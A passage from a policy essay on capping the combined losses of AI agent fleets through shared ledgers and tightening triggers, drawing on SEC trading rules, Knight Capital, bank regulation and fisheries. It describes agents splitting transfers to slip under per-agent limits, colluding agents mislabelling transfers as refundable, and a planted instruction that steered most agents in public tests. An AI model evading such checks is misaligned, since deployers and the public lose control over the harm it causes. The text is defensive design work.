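Under individual limits, every order was permissible, but the company still exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Those limits were enough for a fleet of ten agents, but with 200 agents, exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance. The ledger kept exposure within the tolerance in every run, and at about the same level for every fleet size.

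The circuit breaker stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the $250,000 tolerance. Even without a delay, it acted slightly too late, because the order that brought losses to that level had already gone through. A 50-step delay lasted as long as the price alert, so the breaker prevented very little.

The ledger's figure is 0.48 because it cautiously charges 52% of an order's value when the average loss is 25%. An account that has reached its $250,000 limit therefore represents about $120,000 of actual exposure. The company leaves roughly half of its tolerance unused in return for safety.

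The simulation also included an attack that split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to satisfy the individual limits. Under those limits alone, the whole transfer got through, and exposure rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000 no matter how small the pieces were, because many small charges add up to the same total as one large charge.

That still nearly used up the company's limit, so the attack could also block honest agents' orders. Restricting each agent to 5% of the limit cut the attacker's share to $200,000. The ledger is weaker against patient attackers because its accounts reset each period. When an attack was spread over three periods, 72% of it got through.

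### Work the ledger refuses

The ledger allowed every order placed before the price alert, but only 14% of the 125 placed during it. Blocking the rest could be expensive, since the agents had good reason to buy before prices rose further. The ledger also blocked ordinary orders after the alert, because the agents had used up the limit for that period.

Raising the limit lets more orders through but shifts more of the risk to the company. When the limit was halved, 93% of ordinary orders still went through. Doubling it to $500,000 allowed more orders during the alert, but the company exceeded its $250,000 tolerance in up to a third of the runs. At that limit, a full account represents about $240,000 of exposure on average, so a slightly unlucky run can exceed the tolerance.

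Two adjustments recovered much of the lost work. Giving groups of agents their own limits within the company's total raised the share of one group's orders that went through from 48% to 89% when another group went out of control. In a separate test, letting an authorized person or body approve up to 50 extra actions per period raised the share of orders that succeeded after the alert to 93%. It also added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded separately as approved.

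### When the prices are wrong

The ledger limits the total charges, which is useful only if the charges reflect real losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler introduced several errors to test their effects.

| Error | Runs in which exposure exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges are half what they should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers carry the label "refundable" | 77% |
| The price alert also makes recovery harder | 59% |
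| The same, but the ledger corrects its charges after five steps | 39% |

The first error is dangerous because the accounts look healthy while losses build up, so nobody notices it. Charges that are too high cause a more obvious problem. When they were four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed spending went through, which a company would soon question.

Mislabelling let $1 million of the attackers' transfers through, so the program has to identify actions itself rather than accept the agent's description.

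The third error is the hardest to fix. The company normally recovers an average of 75% of a purchase's value, but during the alert it recovered only 25%. The charge for a $15,000 order stayed at $7,800, while the average loss rose from $3,750 to $11,250. This might happen if fifty agents bought the same part and then all tried to return it to suppliers who could not afford the refunds. Raising the charges during the alert helped only if the ledger reacted almost at once, and it was useless after a delay of ten steps.

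Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents to look for evidence that real agents act together. In one test, somebody had planted a malicious instruction where agents with different tasks would read it. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same external action. This supports the idea that one event can trigger a whole fleet of agents, but it does not show how often the resulting losses become harder to recover at the same time.

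Counting each action accurately against the cap also lets an agent do more. When some purchases were refundable and others final, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap that counted every purchase at its full value. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the two kinds of purchase became more alike.

### What the simulation can show

As noted earlier for sub-agents, limits on individual agents do not limit their combined total. The simulation confirms this, and it holds for any fleet because it follows from arithmetic.

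The size of the problem depends on the chosen numbers. The multiple of 48, for example, comes from increasing the fleet from fifty agents to a thousand while keeping the tolerance at $250,000. A company with a thousand agents might be larger and able to tolerate more.

The ledger's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because the main test calculated charges from the same probabilities that generated the losses. A real company would have to estimate those probabilities from experience. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that using the true probabilities makes the ledger look safer than it would be in practice, while the lack of refunds in the simulation makes it look more restrictive. The simulated agents also generated orders at random, so they could not look for a way around the check, as a language model might.

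### A pre-trade check already in force

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required a similar check in financial markets since 2011. Its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, for customers or for themselves. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. They must also catch apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or clearly unreasonable prices. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

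The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why checking afterwards was not enough. A faulty program could send 1,000 orders a second. If each was for 300 shares at $20, a two-minute delay in noticing the fault would allow 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send orders straight to an exchange with no check.

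The SEC decided that brokers must count orders towards the limit when the orders are entered, rather than counting only completed trades as one commenter wanted, because a customer can build up a large exposure before the first trade is complete. Some trading strategies produce many orders that never lead to a trade, so brokers may count orders from these strategies at less than full value if they have a reasonable model of how many will go through and keep checking its accuracy. This discounting is close to Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's idea of a charge, and could fail in the same way if a sudden price movement completed an unusually large share of the orders.

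The SEC also allows a simpler arrangement that needs no shared ledger. A broker with a $1 million limit for a customer can divide it into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it may not use room left at one exchange to raise the limit at another. A deployer could divide a cap among its ordering systems in the same way, but it would then refuse some orders that the total cap would have allowed.

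A Federal Register (2025) notice estimates that each of about 500 brokers spends 160 hours of staff time and $20,500 on hardware and software a year to comply with the rule. At the notice's hourly rate of about $448, this comes to $92,000 per broker, or $46 million in total. Nevertheless, when the SEC proposed abolishing other major trading rules in June 2026, it proposed changing this one only where abolishing the others made that necessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026).

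### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight was updating the program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had counted completed trades and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere and did not retest the old code.

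When the market opened, 212 customer orders set off the old code. With no counter to stop it, the server sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Several checks were missing or did not work:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the program with the customer orders that had entered it.
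- The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account passed it.
- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were complete. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

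Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight built up an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped it within about a second, while the people watching the screens took 45 minutes.

A legal duty to run a check does not ensure that a company runs one. Knight's staff reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data, but it fixed that fault without reviewing its controls as a whole. The SEC's $12 million penalty, in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), was less than 3% of what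 Knight lost when the order-sending program later failed. The inspector's test with fictitious orders, described earlier, could have revealed the gap in Knight's controls.

### High limits and warnings that people can dismiss

A check can also work as designed but stop nothing because its limit is too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about three months of trading and still be allowed. Merrill Lynch disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and paid a $12.5 million penalty.

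The market access rule lets brokers choose their own limits because the SEC did not want to impose one figure on very different businesses. A law that let deployers choose their own caps would also risk caps being set too high, especially if a refused order cost the deployer money and most of the harm fell on others.

A check that only warns is weaker than one that refuses the action. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*, the trader overrode a pop-up alert without scrolling down to read all the warnings. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that no "hard block" existed to reject the whole order, according to an LBC report with the same headline.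 An AI agent could override a warning just as easily if the software lets it continue after acknowledging one.

### What a law on agents would have to require

The check has to run outside the agent, and the agent must be unable to act without passing it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an action should go ahead only if every relevant control approves it. A fault in the checking system would then stop the agent. That is safe for most purchases, but one broken server could halt all of a company's agents.

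Tallam points out that most existing access-control software checks each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. Such software would apply the same check to a fleet's fiftieth order as to its first. A law that required only "authorisation before each action" could therefore leave the total unlimited. To cap the total, the law would also have to require a shared running total and a reservation for each pending action.

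The calculation is fast. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger took 2.6 millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge, but it ran on one machine and kept its records only in memory. A real ledger must survive a crash and stay consistent across several machines, which takes longer. If the machines compare records only later, two of them can spend the same allowance, and the ledger can then only report the breach after it has happened.

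The law also has to decide who controls the check. The SEC does not let brokers hand control of the financial limits to customers, because customers would then be policing themselves. For an agent, a bank or an ordering platform could control the check, but each sees only some of what the agent does. The deployer can see everything but has an interest in generous limits. A workable compromise would have the deployer run the ledger, banks and platforms enforce their own shares of the cap, and the regulator test both.

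Deciding how much to charge an action against a cap is harder for agents than for brokers, because a share order has a price and a quantity, while a deleted record or a disclosed address has neither. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for losses that have no common unit, so a law could cap financial losses, deletions and disclosures separately without converting them all into dollars. For common actions, a regulator could publish minimum charges, such as the full value of a non-refundable order and part of the value of one with a tested right to cancel, then compare the charges with what companies actually recovered. Until there is enough experience, the charges should err on the high side, because companies will report charges that block their work but may never notice charges that are too low.

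Finally, the check has to cover every channel through which an agent can act. This is easier in securities markets because US law allows only registered brokers to be members of an exchange. Some other trading systems admitted customers who were not brokers, so the SEC required the systems' operators to check those customers' orders.

An agent has no such single point of entry. The purchasing agent might order through the company's system, pay by card on a website or accept a supplier's terms by email, and a ledger connected only to the ordering system would miss the last two. The deployer could keep all passwords and payment details in the checking program, so that the agent can act only through that program. Email is harder to check because the program would have to recognise when a message accepts an offer. A legislature could make an agent's order binding only if it carried a reservation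 number from the ledger, but a supplier may not know that an agent wrote the email. Where the check cannot reliably cover a channel, the law would have to bar the agent from using it or require a person to approve each use.

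## Input limits that tighten as an outcome cap approaches

A pre-commit check needs an up-to-date total before every action, but some totals arrive too late. For example, the manufacturer's supervisor sees the purchasing agent's open commitments only after a six-hour delay. In such cases the law can combine an input limit with an outcome cap. The input limit is loose while the recorded total is low and tightens automatically as the total approaches the cap. The level at which it starts to tighten is called the threshold trigger.

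The arrangement works in four steps:

1. Software adds up the open commitments of all the deployer's agents.
2. It compares the total with the trigger, which lies below the cap.
3. If the total has reached the trigger, the software cuts what the agents may use, such as their budget, running time or tools.
4. Once the company has paid or cancelled enough orders to bring the total down to a lower level, the software restores what it cut.

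The tightened limit has to apply to an input that strongly affects the capped total. Reducing the purchasing agent's tokens would do little to limit its spending, because a $40,000 order takes hardly more tokens than a $400 one. Reducing its spending authority limits the total directly. The agent should also keep any tool that lowers the total, such as the ability to cancel orders.

### Where the trigger has to lie

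Suppose the cap is *C*, the agent's highest possible pace is *r*, and *L* is the time from the moment the total reaches the trigger until the restriction takes effect. The records may also understate the total by up to *e*. If the trigger is *θ*, the actual total may be as high as *θ* + *e* when the records would first show *θ*. The agent can then add up to *rL* before the restriction stops it. The total stays within the cap only if *θ* + *e* + *rL* ≤ *C*, so the highest safe trigger is

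*θ* = *C* − *rL* − *e*.

For the purchasing agent, the cap is $100,000 and the lag is six hours. With no measurement error, the trigger depends only on the agent's highest pace:

| Highest pace | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| $2,500 an hour | $85,000 |
| $5,000 an hour | $70,000 |
| $10,000 an hour | $40,000 |
| $50,000 an hour | −$200,000 |

At $5,000 an hour, the agent adds $30,000 during the lag and stops at exactly $100,000. At $50,000 an hour, the formula gives a negative number, so no trigger works. The agent passes the cap before its first order appears in the records. A trigger therefore also needs a standing limit on pace. With a six-hour lag, that limit must be below $16,667 an hour for the trigger to be above zero.

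The daily ceiling of $40,000 can serve as the standing limit, because an agent that has used it up must wait until the next day. If the agent works only during the day and the records catch up overnight, they are never missing more than $40,000 of orders, so the trigger can be $60,000. An agent that works around the clock could order $40,000 of parts just before midnight and another $40,000 just after, so its trigger would have to be $20,000.

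A trigger cannot stop a single action larger than the whole cap, such as the $180,000 supply agreement, so the agent must never have the contract-signing tool without a person's approval.

### A ladder with three steps

A single trigger that stops all orders at $70,000 leaves much of the cap unused if the agent is working slowly when it reaches that amount. Several triggers that slow the agent in stages leave less of it unused, because an agent that has already slowed down adds less to the total during the lag, so the final stop can be set closer to the cap.

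| Recorded total reaches | Restriction | Lifted when the total falls to |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | The maximum pace falls from $5,000 to $2,500 an hour | $35,000 |
| $75,000 | The maximum pace falls to $1,000 an hour, and a person approves any order the company cannot cancel | $65,000 |
| $90,000 | The agent may place no new orders but can still cancel old ones | $80,000 |

In the worst case, the agent works at the maximum pace throughout and the company does not pay for anything. The total reaches $75,000 by the time the first restriction takes effect, $90,000 by the second and $96,000 by the third. The remaining $4,000 allows for measurement error.

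Each restriction ends at a lower level than the one that triggers it. If the agent stopped at $90,000 and could restart as soon as the total fell below that figure, a $2,000 payment would restart it and the next $2,000 order would stop it again. A gap of $10,000 equals five of the agent's usual orders. A wider gap would mean fewer but longer interruptions.

### The case for leaving the agent alone until the cap

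Restrictions below the cap prevent useful work, and there is a mathematical argument against them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that develops a technology without knowing whether it will prove beneficial or harmful. The company learns more as it goes but does not share what it learns. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or how quickly, and can only charge it based on how far development has gone. Given the same information, the company would always want to go at least as far as the regulator would, for instance because some of the harm falls on other people.

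Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed fee with a hard quota gives the regulator the best result it can guarantee in the worst case. If *l* is the level of development, the company pays

- a fixed fee *λ* if *l* ≤ *L*\*
- a prohibitive amount if *l* > *L*\*,

where *L*\* is the level that would be best for the company and the regulator combined, given what both believe at the start.

Below the quota, the company pays no extra charge for going further. If it discovers a danger and stops, the regulator would want it to stop too. A charge that rose with each step could make the company stop when the regulator would want it to continue. The quota is meant to stop a company that is just optimistic enough to carry on when a regulator with the same information would not. Without a quota, the worst case for the regulator can be arbitrarily bad in some of the paper's examples.

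This argument is a reason to start restrictions no earlier than the lag and measurement error require, but not a reason to replace the ladder with a simple cap. The quota in the model takes effect instantly, whereas a cap on the purchasing agent takes effect six hours late, and the ladder makes up for that delay. Development in the model is also irreversible, while the purchasing agent's open commitments fall whenever the company pays a bill.

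Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a regulator that learns over time. The best quota then rises or falls only as the regulator's own beliefs about the danger change. By the same reasoning, a legislature could let a regulator raise the cap on agents as it gains evidence that they are safe, but not just because a deployer is confident in its own agent.

### Restrictions on weakening US banks

Congress created a system of this kind for American banks in 1991, after regulators had failed to act in time during a wave of savings and loan failures. The system, called prompt corrective action, tightens limits on a bank in steps as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what the bank owns minus what it owes. It has to stay above a minimum rather than below a cap, but the principle is the same.

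eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) contains the current version for national banks. It uses several capital ratios, two of which appear below. A bank that falls short on any of them drops to a lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | Main restrictions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
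| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | None |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must file a recovery plan, limit its growth and get approval for certain expansions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Limits on senior executives' pay |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less, on a slightly broader measure of capital | Limits on the bank's activities and on some debt payments |

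Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. The other restrictions in the table start automatically when a bank has notice of its category, usually through its own quarterly report. An undercapitalised bank that does not file a plan on time faces the restrictions of the next category down. Regulators can approve a plan only if any company that controls the bank guarantees the plan, and the guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised for four quarters in a row.

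The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system after the 2008 financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010:

- 270 failed, and every one of them caused a loss to the fund that insures deposits
- 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks
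- 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund
- 30 were open and in neither kind of trouble.

Nearly half of the failures came after the bank had spent two quarters or less below the threshold. The failed banks that had gone through the process cost the fund about a third of their assets, much the same share as the 25 banks that failed without going through it.

These figures do not show that the restrictions were useless. The 25 other banks were generally larger, and banks that raised capital to avoid the restrictions are not among the 569. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and helped close failing ones in an orderly way. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reported a similar defence from a Federal Reserve official, who accepted that the triggers came late and did not prevent losses to the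 fund, but said they made regulators deal with failing banks promptly and consistently.

The main weakness is that capital falls late. A bank's loans, earnings or management usually deteriorate first, and its capital falls only when it records the losses. An older GAO report, *Bank Supervision*, described capital as a lagging indicator. GAO thought regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases the report covered.

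Two failures in March 2023 showed that a bank can collapse without crossing any of the thresholds. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the main capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 10% at Signature Bank and 12% at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company. Both banks had grown very quickly and relied on large uninsured deposits, which worried customers tend to withdraw. Regulators had raised concerns about both banks' risk management and access to cash since 2018. They took formal action against Signature only the day before it failed, and had not completed an action against Silicon Valley Bank. The failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

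GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on other signs of trouble, such as interest-rate risk or poor management. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing the capital ratios with a measure of how well a bank could cover its bad loans and other nonperforming assets. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the deposit insurance fund, thought new triggers would cost little to introduce, but warned that signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August, the Federal Reserve was still reviewing when its staff should move from raising concerns to taking formal action.

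The purchasing agent is in one respect an easier case than a bank, because stopping its orders immediately stops its open commitments from growing, while restricting a bank's growth does nothing about the bad loans it has already made. A cap on the losses an agent causes would be closer to the banking case. If the agent bought defective parts, the loss might appear only months later, when customers returned the finished products. The lag in the formula would then have to include those months, which would make a useful trigger impossible. A regulator would need an earlier sign, such as the share of orders going to suppliers the company had never used before.

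### Catch limits and closing dates in US fisheries

US fisheries law sets an annual catch limit for most fish stocks and restricts fishing as the catch approaches that limit. The restrictions usually include size limits, limits on the catch per trip, gear restrictions and seasonal closures, according to *Ending Overfishing Through Annual Catch Limits*.

*Frequent Questions*, from NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency in charge of marine fishing, explains that the law also leaves margins for error. Scientists estimate the catch above which overfishing occurs, then recommend a lower maximum because the estimate is uncertain. Regional councils set the annual catch limit at or below that maximum. They can also set a target below that limit because managers cannot control the catch precisely. These margins serve the same purpose as *e* and *rL* in the trigger formula.

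Reporting lags vary widely between fisheries. Commercial fish dealers report their purchases every week. The main survey of recreational fishing covers two-month periods, and its results arrive about 45 days after each one ends. A fish caught on 1 May may therefore not appear in the figures until 15 August, 106 days later. Legal procedure can add to the delay. Under one set of federal rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, restrictions can start no earlier than seven days after the agency files a notice.

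With such long lags, managers often have to set the closing date for recreational fishing before the season opens. *Leveraging statistical models to improve pre-season forecasting and in-season management* (Hyman, Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Managers take the average daily catch for the same month in the last three years when fishing was open, then work out how many days it will take to reach the limit.

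This method fails if people fish harder when the season is shorter. Suppose the limit is 150,000 pounds and anglers have been catching 10,000 pounds a day, so the projection allows a 15-day season. If anglers respond by making twice as many trips per day, they catch 300,000 pounds, double the limit.

Managers of gag, a grouper in the Gulf of Mexico, cut the catch limit by 80% and shortened the recreational season from 214 days in 2022 to 49 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Anglers still exceeded the limit in 2023 and, on preliminary figures, in 2024. Hyman and colleagues built a model that accounts for season length. It predicted catches better than the usual method and can estimate the chance of exceeding the limit for any season length.

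The rush can also subside. Powers and Anson (2018), in *Compression and relaxation of fishing effort*, studied red snapper anglers, who had fished more per day as seasons got shorter. In 2017 managers allowed a three-day season, then unexpectedly added 39 days. Daily effort fell during the longer season, which suggests that people rush less when they expect more time.

A limit that needs a new decision can take effect too late. Moore (2025), in *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood*, reports that recreational anglers caught more than double their quota of greater amberjack in 2024, so the season should not have opened in 2025. NOAA Fisheries had to issue regulations to keep it closed but did not do so on time, and fishing continued for nearly a month in September. Moore works for Ocean Conservancy, which campaigns for stricter protection of fish stocks. An agent's input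 limits should tighten automatically, as the restrictions on banks do.

Poor data can also make managers too strict. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the surveys often lacked the detail needed to manage catches during the season. Imprecise estimates sometimes led managers to close seasons early and reduce later limits.

The overall record is nevertheless fairly good. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* reports that about 91% of stocks stayed within their annual catch limits that year. Of the 372 stocks with a known status, 23 were subject to overfishing. Another 150 had no known status, and for some stocks it can take years to find out whether a limit has worked. Other fishing rules and natural conditions also affect these figures, so they cannot show how much the closures achieved. They suggest that limits can usually hold despite imperfect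 data, but the gag fishery shows that a projection can fail badly when the people it covers change their behaviour.

### How agents and deployers might respond

Agents could rush as anglers do. If two purchasing agents share a cap and both can see the total, each has a reason to order next week's parts today, before the other's orders trigger a restriction. A deployer might also instruct its agents to do this. The trigger formula still holds if *r* is the highest pace the agents' software allows for the whole fleet. It fails if the regulator uses the fleet's past average pace, which was the mistake in the gag projections.

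Giving each agent its own share of the cap would remove the race, but would leave part of the cap unused when some agents are idle. Predictable rules for lifting restrictions might also help, because a deployer that knows its agents will return to full pace at $35,000 has less reason to stock up than one that must wait for an official's decision.

Deployers may also keep their totals just below a trigger, as Wells Fargo did with its asset cap. The trigger is supposed to make deployers hold back, but if many companies stay just below it, a single event can push them all over together. Suppose 200 manufacturers each have open euro commitments worth $44,000, and the euro rises 5% against the dollar. Each total rises to $46,200, and the first step of the ladder halves the maximum pace of every company's agents at once. Suppliers that sell to many of these companies could lose a large part of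 their orders in a day. A legislature could avoid this by valuing each order at the exchange rate on the day the agent placed it.

Manipulation of the total by a deployer is more serious. If software measures open commitments only at midnight, a company could have its agent cancel $30,000 of orders at 11 p.m. and place them again after the measurement. Continuous measurement would expose this. A company could also let its records fall behind. If they arrive after 12 hours instead of six, the highest safe trigger for an agent working at $5,000 an hour drops from $70,000 to $40,000. The agent's limits should therefore tighten automatically when records are late, much as a bank that fails to file its recovery plan faces the restrictions of the next category.

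Extra triggers based on early warning signs would be harder to manipulate all at once, but the deposit insurer's objection applies even more strongly to agents because models change every few months. A sign that predicted trouble with one model may not predict it with the next, so a regulator would have to keep testing whether its warning signs still came before breaches.

Some deployers cannot safely stop an agent suddenly. If a hospital uses an agent to order medicines, halting all orders at $90,000 could do far more harm than exceeding a $100,000 cap. The law could reserve part of the cap for essential orders. A $10,000 reserve would require lowering every trigger in the ladder by $10,000 and deciding in advance which medicines were essential. Alternatively, a pharmacist could take over ordering while the agent was stopped, but only if the hospital still had staff who knew how.

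Advance notice would help such deployers prepare, but it would also lengthen the lag. For an agent that works around the clock at up to $5,000 an hour, one day's notice would increase the lag from six to 30 hours and lower the highest safe trigger from $70,000 to −$50,000. The hospital could have a day's notice only if its agent always worked more slowly. At $1,000 an hour, the trigger would again be $70,000.
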